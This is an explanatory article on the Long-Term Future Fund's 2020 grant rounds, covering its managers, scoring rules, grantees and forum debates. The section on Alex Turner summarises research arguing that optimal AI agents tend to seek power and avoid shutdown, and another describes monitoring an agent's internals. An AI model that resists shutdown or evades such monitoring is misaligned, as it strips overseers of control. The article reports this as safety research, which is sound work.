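# The Long-Term Future Fund's September and November 2020 grant rounds

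## The fund, its managers and how they chose grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to projects meant to improve the long-term future, above all by reducing the risk of catastrophes from advanced AI and from pandemics. It began making grants in 2017 and closed in 2026. In 2020 it was part of EA Funds, a group of donation funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran for supporters of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The LTFF was for the longtermists among them, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority.

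In September and November 2020, the fund published two payout reports, which list each round's grants and the managers' reasons for making them. Together they cover 23 grants worth up to $899,697. Most went to individuals, and many paid for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

### The managers and the donors

Five volunteers, chaired by Matt Wage, chose the grants. Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy, and Oliver Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, were already members. Wage had just appointed the other two, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, after each had completed a one-round trial. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) payout report explains that another member, Alex Zhu, had left early in the year and that the managers expected more good applications on AI safety and AI strategy, so they had looked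 for people with a background in both.

Gleave was a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and had earlier worked as a quantitative trader. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI will develop, and wrote summaries of papers for the AI Alignment Newsletter. Hiring experts from such a small field created conflicts of interest. The fund gave money to both organisations in the September round, and each new manager had to sit out one decision. Jonas Vollmer, a former adviser to the fund, had joined CEA as head of EA Funds. He did not vote on grants, but he advised the managers and made decisions on behalf of EA Funds as a whole.

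The money came from donors who gave through EA Funds. By Bergal's figures, they had given about $1.2 million in 2020 by early December. When an unexpected gift of about $715,000 arrived in early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) reopened applications for two more weeks. EA Funds surveyed the donors earlier in 2020 and got lukewarm results. Donors rated how likely they were to recommend the fund to a friend or colleague at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, though some satisfied donors gave low marks only because their friends had no interest in longtermism. Some donors had not expected so many AI grants, and others would have preferred the money to go to established, reputable institutions.

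The managers planned to keep backing individuals and small projects. Habryka gave the main argument in December 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public for four days on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder in the area, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors avoided individuals and young projects because gifts to them were not tax-deductible. CEA had already set up a way to make such grants deductible, and the managers knew enough people to gather references quickly on someone with no track record. Habryka thought that without Open Philanthropy and one other large fund, much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations.

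He also acknowledged that the committee was better at judging people than organisations. If a new group grew to a budget of $1 million a year, he did not think the managers had the capacity to check whether its work justified that much. They also lacked the money to support groups of that size, since funding three organisations at $500,000 a year would have used almost the fund's whole budget.

Gleave had a somewhat different reason for funding individuals. He thought that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 percent a year while still mentoring their recruits properly, and interest in the field had grown much faster than that. A grant could support a promising person until a job opened. It could also make that person easier to hire, because employers are wary of risky candidates and a year of funded work gives them evidence to judge by. Gleave saw these grants as a stopgap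 and expected their share to fall eventually. Other managers were keener on independent research as a permanent way of working, partly because they distrusted the incentives in academia.

### From application to payment

The managers suggested that applicants with a well-developed project spend one to four hours on the application. They first rejected applications that were clearly unsuitable, such as, in Habryka's example, one from a local charity that helps people recycle. The chair assigned each remaining application to a manager, who read it closely, often along with the applicant's earlier work, and might interview the applicant, ask referees or consult specialists. For people coming from other technical fields, Bergal considered how impressive their work was by the standards of that field, and put a lot of weight on whether the proposal made sense and showed an understanding of the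 topic. She did not expect newcomers to AI safety to have a record in it. The committee relied on others when it lacked the relevant knowledge. On a September grant for antiviral research, Bergal wrote that she "largely deferred to the expertise of colleagues working in physics and biorisk".

The managers then scored the application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, and took the average. The bar for funding was 2.5.

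Suppose the five managers score one proposal 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and another 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The first averages 2.6 and passes, while the second averages 2.4 and fails. A majority vote would have rejected both, since only two managers scored each proposal above the bar. The first passes because its two supporters scored it much higher than the second's supporters did.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a later account by the fund's managers, puts the funding bar at 2.0 to 2.5 historically and 2.9 at the time of writing. The managers had warned in 2020 that scores from different rounds were not directly comparable, so a 2.5 in one year may not mean the same as in another.

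Excluding obvious rejections, the fund accepted roughly 15 to 30 percent of applications. Bergal later counted 211 applications and 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million, in all of 2020 (*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 2023). Her usual reason for rejecting a plausible application was that she did not think the project would do enough for the long-term future, even if it went well. Less often, she doubted the applicant could carry it out. Vollmer added that the fund had rejected experienced professionals and professors, one with tens of thousands of citations, whose plans were often excellent but aimed at something other than the long-term future.

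When an application had a passing score, the managers formally only recommended it to CEA, which then did its own due diligence. CEA could pay only for work within its charitable purposes, which ruled out political campaigns, for instance. In practice the managers could remember only a handful of cases where such limits had stopped them, and they could refer an applicant to private donors if the applicant agreed.

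The last step was a write-up, which one manager signed. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) payout report, the managers showed every write-up to the grantee before publishing it. The reports are unusually candid about doubts, but the managers had agreed to take grantees' wishes into account. The prospect of a public write-up still put some people off applying, and in November the fund made its first anonymous grant.

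### What the two rounds paid out

| Payout report | Regular grants | Off-cycle grants | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | 8 grants, $327,900 | 4 grants, $66,300 | $394,200 |
| November 2020 | 10 grants, up to $355,497 | 1 grant, up to $150,000 | up to $505,497 |
| Both | 18 grants, up to $683,397 | 5 grants, up to $216,300 | up to $899,697 |

The managers made off-cycle grants outside the regular application rounds and reported them with a later round. The four in the September report date from November 2019 to January 2020, before the pandemic and before Gleave or Bergal had joined, so a slightly different committee chose them. The November figures are upper limits because some grantees had found a paid job or were still applying for money elsewhere, and might take less.

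About 45 percent of the combined sum went to individual alignment researchers, 35 percent to organisations, outreach, events and AI strategy, and 20 percent to work outside AI, such as forecasting research and voting reform. The fund's reports group grants by the manager who wrote them up, not by purpose, and a few grants fit more than one of the categories used here. For example, a $9,798 grant to a PhD student in AI for COVID-19 research could count as support for an alignment researcher or as work outside AI, but the choice changes the shares by only about one percentage point.

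The fund received three times as many applications in November as in the previous round, and twice as many good ones, judging by average score. The managers' best guess was that better outreach explained the increase, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Compared with the longer trend, the number of applications scoring 2.0 or above was up by only about 20 to 50 percent. The proportion of good applications had fallen, so the five volunteers who read every application had to read more weak ones for each good one.

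After the November grants, the fund had about $315,000 left. Bergal's median guess was that it could use $2 million over the next year without lowering its standards. It had been giving out about $1.5 million a year, or $500,000 a round, by funding whatever met its standards without much concern for the balance. The November round also cost about $500,000, but it would have cost more if the managers hadn't put off two large decisions and several applicants hadn't received money from someone else just before hearing back. If the stronger applications kept coming, $600,000 to $700,000 a round seemed reasonable to her. One other manager also guessed $2 million for the year, and another thought a figure slightly above $1.5 million was more likely.

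### Was the fund too cautious?

The LTFF described its approach as hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes may justify the whole. During the December session, a forum reader questioned whether it still worked that way. The reader had gone through the April, September and November 2020 reports and found no grant that looked obviously foolish, and only one that seemed probably wrong. The reader found this suspicious, because a fund that exists to find opportunities ordinary donors can't evaluate should sometimes make grants that look odd to them. The reader suggested that the managers might be choosing grants that passed both their own careful review and a donor's first glance, and missing some of the best bets because those would look wrong to donors.

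The reader pointed for comparison to the April 2019 round, which had drawn a lot of criticism on the forum. Several of those grants had looked dubious to the reader too at the time, but had since come to look good. If they were good, moderately informed donors are poor judges of the fund's grants, and the fund would be making a mistake by trying to reassure them.

Habryka agreed. He wrote that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants, and that he thought it had "reduced the expected value of the fund by a lot". This pressure was one of the reasons he had become less involved, and he considered Zhu's departure a great loss in this respect.

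Gleave called the fund fairly close to risk-neutral and said that it heard about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little. The managers were deliberately conservative where a project might do serious harm, but he estimated that this affected fewer than one decision in ten. He thought the fund looked cautious from outside because its managers started from the view that most projects will not change the long-term future at all, so a proposal without a clear case behind it is more likely to be worthless than to be a bold bet. A risk-neutral manager with this view will reject many of the same applications as a more optimistic manager who dislikes risk.

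He also thought it was good for donors to be able to understand the grants. Organisations tend to work better when someone can hold them to account, which requires knowing why they spent the money as they did. Donors who can't follow the reasoning will also reasonably give less, so a fund that ignores them may do more good per dollar but have less money to grant. And there might be some value in a fund that people can support without already knowing and trusting its managers. Gleave added that he voted much as he would with his own money, except that he was stricter about conflicts of interest, and admitted that his taste in grants was more conservative than some people's.

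Vollmer said that because the managers averaged their scores, an enthusiastic minority could get a grant approved that a majority would have rejected, as long as the others weren't strongly against it. He thought this system was close to optimal, but said the bar might be a little too high and the fund slightly too risk-averse.

The proviso matters a lot here. With five scores and a bar of 2.5, a manager who gives the maximum of 5 succeeds only if the other four average about 1.9, which is close to what the managers called a good application. A manager who gives −5 can be outvoted only if the other four average almost 4.4. The rule therefore favours a project that two managers love and nobody minds, and makes it very hard to fund one that a manager believes to be harmful. This fits Gleave's wish to be careful about harm, but it does much less to help the kind of grant the forum reader had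 in mind, a strange one in which a single manager sees promise.

Nobody in the exchange could show whether the fund was too cautious, because nobody knew how the rejected projects would have turned out. Gleave wasn't aware of any that had gone on to great success, but he had not looked systematically and would only have heard about those that found money elsewhere. One of the managers suggested a more practical test, checking how the grants on which the managers' scores had differed most had turned out. If those grants had done better than the ones everybody mildly liked, that would be a reason to fund anything that at least one manager was excited about. Vollmer and Gleave both also suggested splitting the fund in two, with one part making grants that donors could easily follow and the other relying on the managers' judgement.

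### How the fund checked on results

All grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money. If a grantee applied again, the managers evaluated the earlier work in detail and tended to set a higher bar for the renewal, since a fund that expects many grants to fail has to stop funding the failures once it can identify them. The managers also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone especially well or badly. They wanted to be more systematic but did not think every grant was worth studying, because so many were small.

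The fund managers made no formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried this for his own work at LessWrong and found that a useful set of predictions took him at least five to ten hours. Getting five rather disagreeable people to agree on what to predict would take longer. Managers did sometimes note down informally what would convince them that a grant was a good idea. The scores were a rough substitute for forecasts, but no one could tell from a score of 3 what to look for a year later. The 2020 grants are harder to judge in hindsight because the fund published no target for most of them.

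The fund has had few outside evaluations. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher who had received a November 2020 grant, evaluated only the fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which Bergal wrote as she stepped down as chair, she listed two grantees from the 2020 rounds discussed here, the video maker Robert Miles and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, among the public grantees who stood out to her. Bergal had helped to choose the grants, and she gave no details of what either grantee had achieved.

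Habryka was still a manager in 2026, when he and his colleagues decided to step back and close the fund. Wage, Toner and Gleave had all left by then. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's outgoing lead cited the many newer funders in AI safety, the managers' other work and the legal difficulty of unusual grants as reasons. EA Funds put the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. It has opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the old managers are due to allocate the LTFF's remaining balance in a last round in late 2026.

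## Grants to individual AI alignment researchers

Eight of the 23 grants, worth up to $407,366 in total, went to people doing research on AI alignment or preparing for a career in it.

| Grantee | Amount | Write-up by | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richard Ngo | up to $150,000 | Bergal | PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and advanced AI |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Habryka | Mathematical theory of advanced AI and its alignment |
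| Lee Sharkey | $44,668 | Bergal | Ways to monitor what happens inside an AI agent as it runs |
| Anonymous PhD student | up to $40,000 | Gleave | Career in technical AI safety |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Habryka | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Joe Collman | $25,000 | Gleave | AI safety via debate |
| Mrinank Sharma | $9,798 | Bergal | Research on lifting and reimposing COVID-19 restrictions |
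| Charlie Rogers-Smith | $7,900 | Wage | Research at Oxford while applying for PhDs |

The managers could not always assess the research themselves. Habryka wrote up two of these grants, to Kosoy and Turner, and supported both mainly because of his confidence in the researchers. He did not fully understand Kosoy's work, and he doubted that Turner's was heading in a useful direction.

### Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory

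Kosoy's $100,000 was the largest regular grant of the two rounds. She was trying to build a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and of how to align it. Her agenda starts from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a learner can do with limited data and computing power. With a theory of AGI, researchers could try to prove that a design will behave well before anyone builds it.

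Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's November report that he had not had the chance to understand Kosoy's research agenda fully, so he relied on references. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few independent researchers, gave strongly positive references. Not all of them considered the agenda the most promising direction in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should have the money to pursue it.

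He did know some of her other work. He had learned from her writing on quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one, and on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. He also admired her critiques of other people's research. This grant excited him more than any other in the round, partly because he had found so few alignment researchers he was excited about.

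He was very enthusiastic for someone who had to judge the agenda largely at second hand. "Worth pursuing" is a fairly low bar, and Kosoy's skill as a critic suggests that she would notice mistakes in her own theory, but it is weaker evidence that the theory would ever apply to a real system. Still, few people could have judged the mathematics directly, and the fund would have had to reject this grant if it only backed work its managers fully understood.

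### Alex Turner and power-seeking

Turner was a PhD student at Oregon State University, and the fund had already supported him in early 2019. The second grant, made off-cycle in January 2020, covered tuition and living expenses.

Turner was already known for his work on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI from causing large side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for cleaning a room quickly might knock over a vase. It is hard to list everything such a robot should leave alone, so Turner proposed penalising it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, which could even be random. Breaking the vase makes any goal that needs an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid the vase even if nobody has programmed it to protect vases.

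Habryka wrote in 2019 that this kind of work was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on what he saw as the core alignment problems. Without the endorsement of other researchers he trusted, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches, and he did not think he would have recommended so large a grant. But those researchers were excited about the work, and Habryka also liked that Turner had publicly reviewed mathematics textbooks, started on problems before he felt fully prepared, and asked for criticism early. Turner later quoted Habryka's doubts in a LessWrong question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*.

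In the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, Habryka explained that by the time of the second grant he was still sceptical, but more open to the possibility that the work would produce something interesting. He also argued that it is generally better to pursue a promising approach that many people doubt than one already known to be good, because someone else will probably pursue the known one anyway.

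The new project was about power. Several researchers had argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would want resources and would want to stay switched on, since it can't do much towards its goal once it is off. Critics replied that this simply attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the claim precise. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan for its rewards. They defined the power it has in a state *s* as

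POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect starting from *s*, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the first factor converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay forever or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3.

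A small example shows why avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in state A, in state B, or switched off. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. Being off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 other states instead of two, being off would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

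"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, which is not how AI developers choose rewards. The authors acknowledged this, and also that trained systems are rarely optimal and usually can't observe their whole environment. They wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and colleagues published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Turner acknowledged support from the LTFF. The first version had appeared in December 2019, a month before the second grant, so that grant can't have funded the start of the project. It may have paid for some of the work between the first version and the published one.

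*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) later extended the theory to agents that do not act optimally, and Turner wrote his doctoral thesis (2022) on both power-seeking and side effects. But he was already losing confidence in the approach. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from advanced AI.

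He was harsher in a 2022 retrospective, *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He was proud of the papers but thought he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and that he had stuck with them partly because proving theorems felt comfortable. He called his own impact measure "pointless for AGI alignment". One commenter, who had also given up on impact measures, defended the power-seeking work, saying they had often sent the paper to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because a formal conference publication was a much better reference for them than the older informal essays.

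By October 2024 Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper. He objected that its theory treats reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, and a system trained this way need not end up pursuing reward. This is a serious problem if the paper's main practical use has been to persuade machine learning researchers, because it may have persuaded some of them for the wrong reason. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also examines how far theorems like Turner's bear on whether AI may soon pose an existential risk.

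Turner came to hold a view of impact measures close to Habryka's original one. Habryka's other bet, on Turner as a researcher, is harder to judge. Turner moved from theory to experiments and joined Google DeepMind, where his work included steering language models by editing their internal activity. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), he described fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside before leaving. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported his complaint that the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance.

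### Richard Ngo's PhD

Ngo's grant, the largest in either round, covered tuition and living expenses for a three-year PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. He had applied after the deadline for university funding and would otherwise have had to wait another year for it. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind, where he would have continued to do mostly engineering, and Bergal wanted him to do philosophy full-time. She thought his report *AGI safety from first principles* was the best account she knew of why AGI might threaten humanity's existence.

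Ngo's topic was the analogy between how human intelligence developed and how AGI might. He wrote in his application that most beliefs about future AI systems, such as the belief that they will pursue large-scale goals, rest on loose comparisons with humans. He wanted to make the comparison more careful by drawing on cognitive science and evolution. He cited work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimisation as a good example. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things and use contraception. Training might similarly produce an AI with goals that differ from what its developers rewarded.

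Ngo also complained that early arguments about AI risk had applied formal ideas such as utility maximisation where they did not fit. Turner later made a similar criticism of his own theorems. In the same year, the fund paid for both Turner's formal theory of perfect reward-maximisers and the work of Ngo, a philosopher who distrusted that style of argument. Funding both seems reasonable, since the fund's managers were unsure which approach would work.

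Bergal raises no doubts about the grant in the write-up, but $150,000 may have been a high price for what it achieved. If Cambridge would have funded Ngo a year later, the grant mainly let him start a year earlier. The fund limited this risk by making $150,000 a maximum. Ngo was applying for money elsewhere and was to return part of the grant if he got it. One commenter on the forum copy of the November report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020) praised this arrangement because it let people start on time while saving the fund's money for work that nobody else would pay for.

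### Lee Sharkey's year before a PhD

Sharkey wanted to spend the year before his PhD looking for ways to monitor an AI agent's internal processes while it runs. An agent can behave well while something undesirable is happening internally, and a monitor that caught this in time would let people intervene before it affected the agent's behavior. The idea overlaps with interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but Sharkey's methods would also have to run in real time. He planned to review the existing literature and then try the most promising methods.

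As a master's student at ETH Zurich, Sharkey had worked with the neuroscientist Valerio Mante, who used dynamical systems analysis to understand neural network models of the brain. This analysis tracks how a network's internal state changes over time and looks for patterns in its path. Bergal wasn't sure the method would scale to real-time monitoring. She was more impressed by preliminary work he had shared with the fund, which suggested to her that he could make progress on his own. She also sent his proposal to a few AI safety researchers, including some interpretability specialists, and they thought the direction was potentially promising.

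### Three smaller grants

Collman's $25,000 grant renewed one of $10,000 that the fund had made in November 2019 for work on AI safety via debate. In this proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that a person who could not answer the question alone can still tell which side has the better case, because each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Since the first grant, Collman had begun working with Beth Barnes at OpenAI, who was testing debate with human participants. He planned to help with those tests, build simplified environments for debate and try machine learning algorithms in them. Gleave set a fairly high bar for independent research and thought Collman had met it by making progress alone and finding an established collaborator. He also hoped the grant would give Collman something to show employers.

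Sharma's grant paid his living expenses during a break from his PhD at Oxford, so he could work with Imperial College London's COVID-19 response team on what happens when governments lift restrictions and then bring them back. Bergal did not expect the work to do much for the long-term future. She saw the grant as an investment in Sharma, who ran Oxford's AI safety group and was quickly building a reputation. NeurIPS had selected one of his papers on pandemic restrictions for a spotlight talk, and another, still under review, was getting a lot of attention online. Her main reservation was that the fund should hesitate to pay for work that funders with near-term aims could cover. But the opportunity was brief, and Fast Grants, an obvious alternative funder, had paused applications.

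Rogers-Smith was finishing a master's in statistics at Oxford. He planned to apply for PhDs over the following year while working with the Oxford professor Yarin Gal and two researchers Gal supervised, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. Wage thought that Gal was better placed to judge the plan and that Gal's group could probably fund it, but not immediately. The $7,900 was meant to support Rogers-Smith until the group could fund him or he found another position.

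### The disagreement over independent research

Gleave's high bar for Collman reflected a wider disagreement among the managers. When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions in December 2020, he said it was hard to do great work independently. He was still open to funding independent work, but he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Organisations offer structure and mentorship, and he thought working alone was especially risky for anyone who might want a more traditional career later.

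One forum user replied that there weren't enough jobs, and that entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence of how good a person would be. Bergal agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the competition, and said he often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have got in a few years before. But he saw the grants as a stopgap, and would rather help organisations grow faster than have a large share of the field working alone permanently.

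Another argument for independence in the forum discussion was that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors themselves. This is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out the people who didn't succeed. More generally, Habryka thought that much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited individuals and small teams, since many people needed to explore many different directions.

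Some managers distrusted academic incentives. In his write-up of a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, Habryka recalled authors who had cut their papers' most important points about alignment during peer review. Turner's retrospective suggests that leaving academia would not solve this problem. He was a PhD student, but much of the pressure he described came from LessWrong, where he had worried about upvotes and harsh criticism in the comments. Gleave had named LessWrong among the places that make independent research more workable.

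The managers disagreed less about the eight grants than their general views might suggest. Only Kosoy, Sharkey and Collman were independent researchers, and they received about 42 percent of the money. Sharkey was about to start a PhD, and Gleave hoped that Collman's work would help him find an employer or another funder. Kosoy was therefore the clearest case of the fund backing independent work for its own sake. Someone doing such work needs another grant when the first runs out. A forum user pointed out that the fund seemed to renew few grants to individuals, which might push people back into safer jobs. Habryka shared this worry and said that the managers had not found a great solution.

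### The anonymous grant

The anonymous PhD student's university salary was low enough to interfere with research. The student couldn't afford a new laptop, for example, and the managers thought money worries were raising the risk of burnout. Gleave wrote that the student had a strong record in technical AI research and a clear interest in pursuing safety in the long term, but strongly preferred not to have a personalised public write-up. The managers agreed to withhold the name because they thought the grant was valuable and wanted other applicants to know that anonymous grants were possible.

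The fund managers also recognised that donors would find it harder to hold them to account. All five supported the grant, and none had a conflict of interest. They then asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher with no affiliation to the fund, to review it. Shah considered it clearly above the bar. His main concern was that the student might leave safety research after graduating, but he thought this risk was relatively minor. Gleave asked readers whether the fund should make more such grants.

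One commenter on the forum strongly supported anonymous grants, provided that someone outside the fund reviewed each one. The commenter argued that a graduate student doesn't necessarily benefit from being publicly known as well funded, and that people who value their privacy might otherwise look for less public grants on other topics or leave research. The commenter disclosed having received one LTFF grant and applied for another, but had no interest in an anonymous one.

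Larks, who writes an annual review of AI safety charities, was more worried. Larks felt fairly confident that this grant was decent, given Gleave's description and Shah's review, and understood why someone might want privacy. But Larks objected to the practice because it weakens donors' ability to oversee the fund, and would have weakened it more if the managers had published fewer details.

Shah's review gave donors some protection against favouritism and poor judgement when the managers made the grant, although the managers chose the reviewer and the field is small enough that Shah had also co-written Turner's paper. But donors can't identify the student, so they can't find out whether the student stayed in safety research.

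## Grants for organisations, outreach, events and AI strategy

Ten of the grants, totalling $312,415, went to organisations, events, a video maker and people working on AI strategy (the study of how AI will develop and how institutions should respond).

| Grantee | Amount | Write-up by | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $75,000 | Habryka | Hiring a research engineer |
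| AI Impacts | $75,000 | Gleave | Research on how and when advanced AI will develop |
| Robert Miles | $60,000 | Habryka | Videos on AI safety, and media help for safety organisations |
| CaSPAR, a student camp | $26,300 and $32,660 | Habryka | Summer camps for Cambridge students |
| Nick Hollman | $24,000 | Toner | Long-term challenges of AI in the courts |
| Alexis Carlier | $5,000 | Bergal | Survey of AI risk researchers |
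| Claudia Shi | $5,000 | Toner | Social event at a machine learning conference |
| Gopal Sarma | $5,000 | Wage | Workshop on verified software |
| Sam Clarke | $4,455 | Toner | Moving costs for a research assistant |

### Robert Miles's videos

Miles explains AI safety on YouTube, on his own channel and on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. The fund first supported him in April 2019, and Habryka treated the new grant mostly as a renewal.

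In the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, Habryka repeated his reasons from 2019. Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, mostly in computer science, and kept politics out of it. He was trying to interest future researchers rather than reach the largest possible audience, and he often asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations. The videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views in 2019, and by September 2020 the average had risen about fivefold. Habryka was unsure how much engagement those views represented, but he would not have been surprised if more than 15 percent of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had found it through Miles's channel.

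Habryka's main worry was that the videos would succeed and do harm by growing the field. He thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was harmful for the field to grow at that time. Rapid growth could popularise bad ideas, attract people without the background or talent to contribute much, and make the field harder to coordinate. He trusted Miles to take appropriate action if this happened. That is fairly weak protection, since the damage would probably show up slowly, and by then Miles could stop making videos but couldn't undo the growth.

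The public argument was about how much Miles produced. A forum reader who enjoyed the videos pointed out that Miles had published only four or five in the past year, and suspected that if the fund offered $60,000 as a one-year job, it could find someone who would make many more. Vollmer replied that Miles had also made three videos for Computerphile, bringing the total to about seven, and had recorded a podcast version of the AI Alignment Newsletter. The reader wasn't impressed by the podcast, which as far as they remembered was just Miles reading the newsletter aloud.

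Other commenters thought that counting videos was the wrong approach. One argued that the audience was the hard part to replace, because a newcomer would need three to ten years to build one that size, and an established YouTuber might want $300,000 to $1 million a year to risk changing subject. Another commenter put Miles's output at 500,000 views, or about 80,000 hours watched. If those views came in one year, $60,000 works out to 75 cents an hour. Vollmer added that most YouTubers would distort the ideas so much that their videos might do more harm than good.

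One commenter looked up other successful explainers, including CGP Grey and Veritasium, and concluded that about ten main videos a year was normal. Someone else checked 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel, and found it made closer to 20. The first commenter accepted this and thought Miles could plausibly make a couple more each year.

Another argument for the grant was that the fund had to choose among the applications it received. It had to ask whether funding Miles was a better use of the money than funding the next applicant, rather than compare him with a hypothetical, more productive Miles. This defends the decision well, but it is a weaker defence of the fund's general approach. The managers were already considering advertising for work they wanted to fund, which is roughly what the reader had in mind.

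The reader ended up "pretty convinced". The point about the audience is persuasive, but it also gives some support to the original complaint, because if Miles could show any new video to 100,000 people, each video he didn't make was a larger loss.

The best later evidence on Miles comes from *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025). Its author asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The author also scored each channel with a formula:

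score = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

"Audience" measures how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" how well the videos convey something important, and "message" how much the rater agrees with their content. Miles was bound to do well on this measure, since his average video is the standard for fidelity and the author raised his audience rating because so many people had named him. Another YouTuber, who thought the ratings undervalued his own channel, objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest and shows his face on screen.

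The underlying numbers are uncertain too. The author assumed that Miles's work had cost $1 million over ten years and that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of it, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, that people had watched 46 million minutes on his own channel, and that his AI videos on Computerphile added an estimated 97 million. His numbers give about 480 minutes per dollar. But $300,000 is probably too low, because the author counted unpaid work as a cost for every channel and Miles had funded his early videos himself.

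The post also gives $300,000 as the amount Miles received from the LTFF alone. If both figures are right, the fund supplied nearly all of his grant money, which would make it easier to credit with some of his later success than if it had been one of many funders. However, Miles got his total from an AI research tool, which may have used the same public records. Nobody has separated the effect of the September 2020 grant from that of the others.

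In *Rob Miles Top AI Safety Communicator*, Shapira presents Miles as having spent over a decade trying to warn people about a danger they still treat as an interesting puzzle. In 2019, Habryka liked that Miles portrayed alignment as a set of interesting technical problems.

### CHAI after Rohin Shah

CHAI is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by Stuart Russell in 2016. It wanted to hire an engineer to help its researchers build and run machine learning experiments. Gleave withdrew from the discussion and the vote because he was a student there. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, had more doubts about it than the other managers who supported it.

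Shah was about to leave CHAI for DeepMind. Habryka thought that Shah accounted for a large fraction of CHAI's impact, mainly by explaining other people's research and building up the field, and he didn't see the rest of the group doing the same. He was also sceptical of safety research that stays close to mainstream machine learning. Besides the cases where authors had cut important points during peer review, he knew of papers with added simulations whose results anyone could have predicted. The simulations complicated the papers and distracted from their general arguments.

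Habryka also did not expect the money to get more research out of Russell, who had a very strong record but might lose time to managing a larger organisation. In the grant's favour, CHAI had probably helped Shah do his work, and Habryka was fairly optimistic that it would find other people as good. Students there also said that earlier engineers had enabled them to do substantially better work. Habryka thought there was about a 20 percent chance that he would change his mind about the value of similar grants.

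Habryka assessed the application mainly as general support for CHAI, though the money was requested to hire an engineer. This made the grant harder to justify, because the evidence for hiring engineers was stronger than the evidence that CHAI would find another researcher like Shah. But his approach was probably right, because if CHAI would have hired the engineer anyway, the grant paid for whatever CHAI did with the money it saved.

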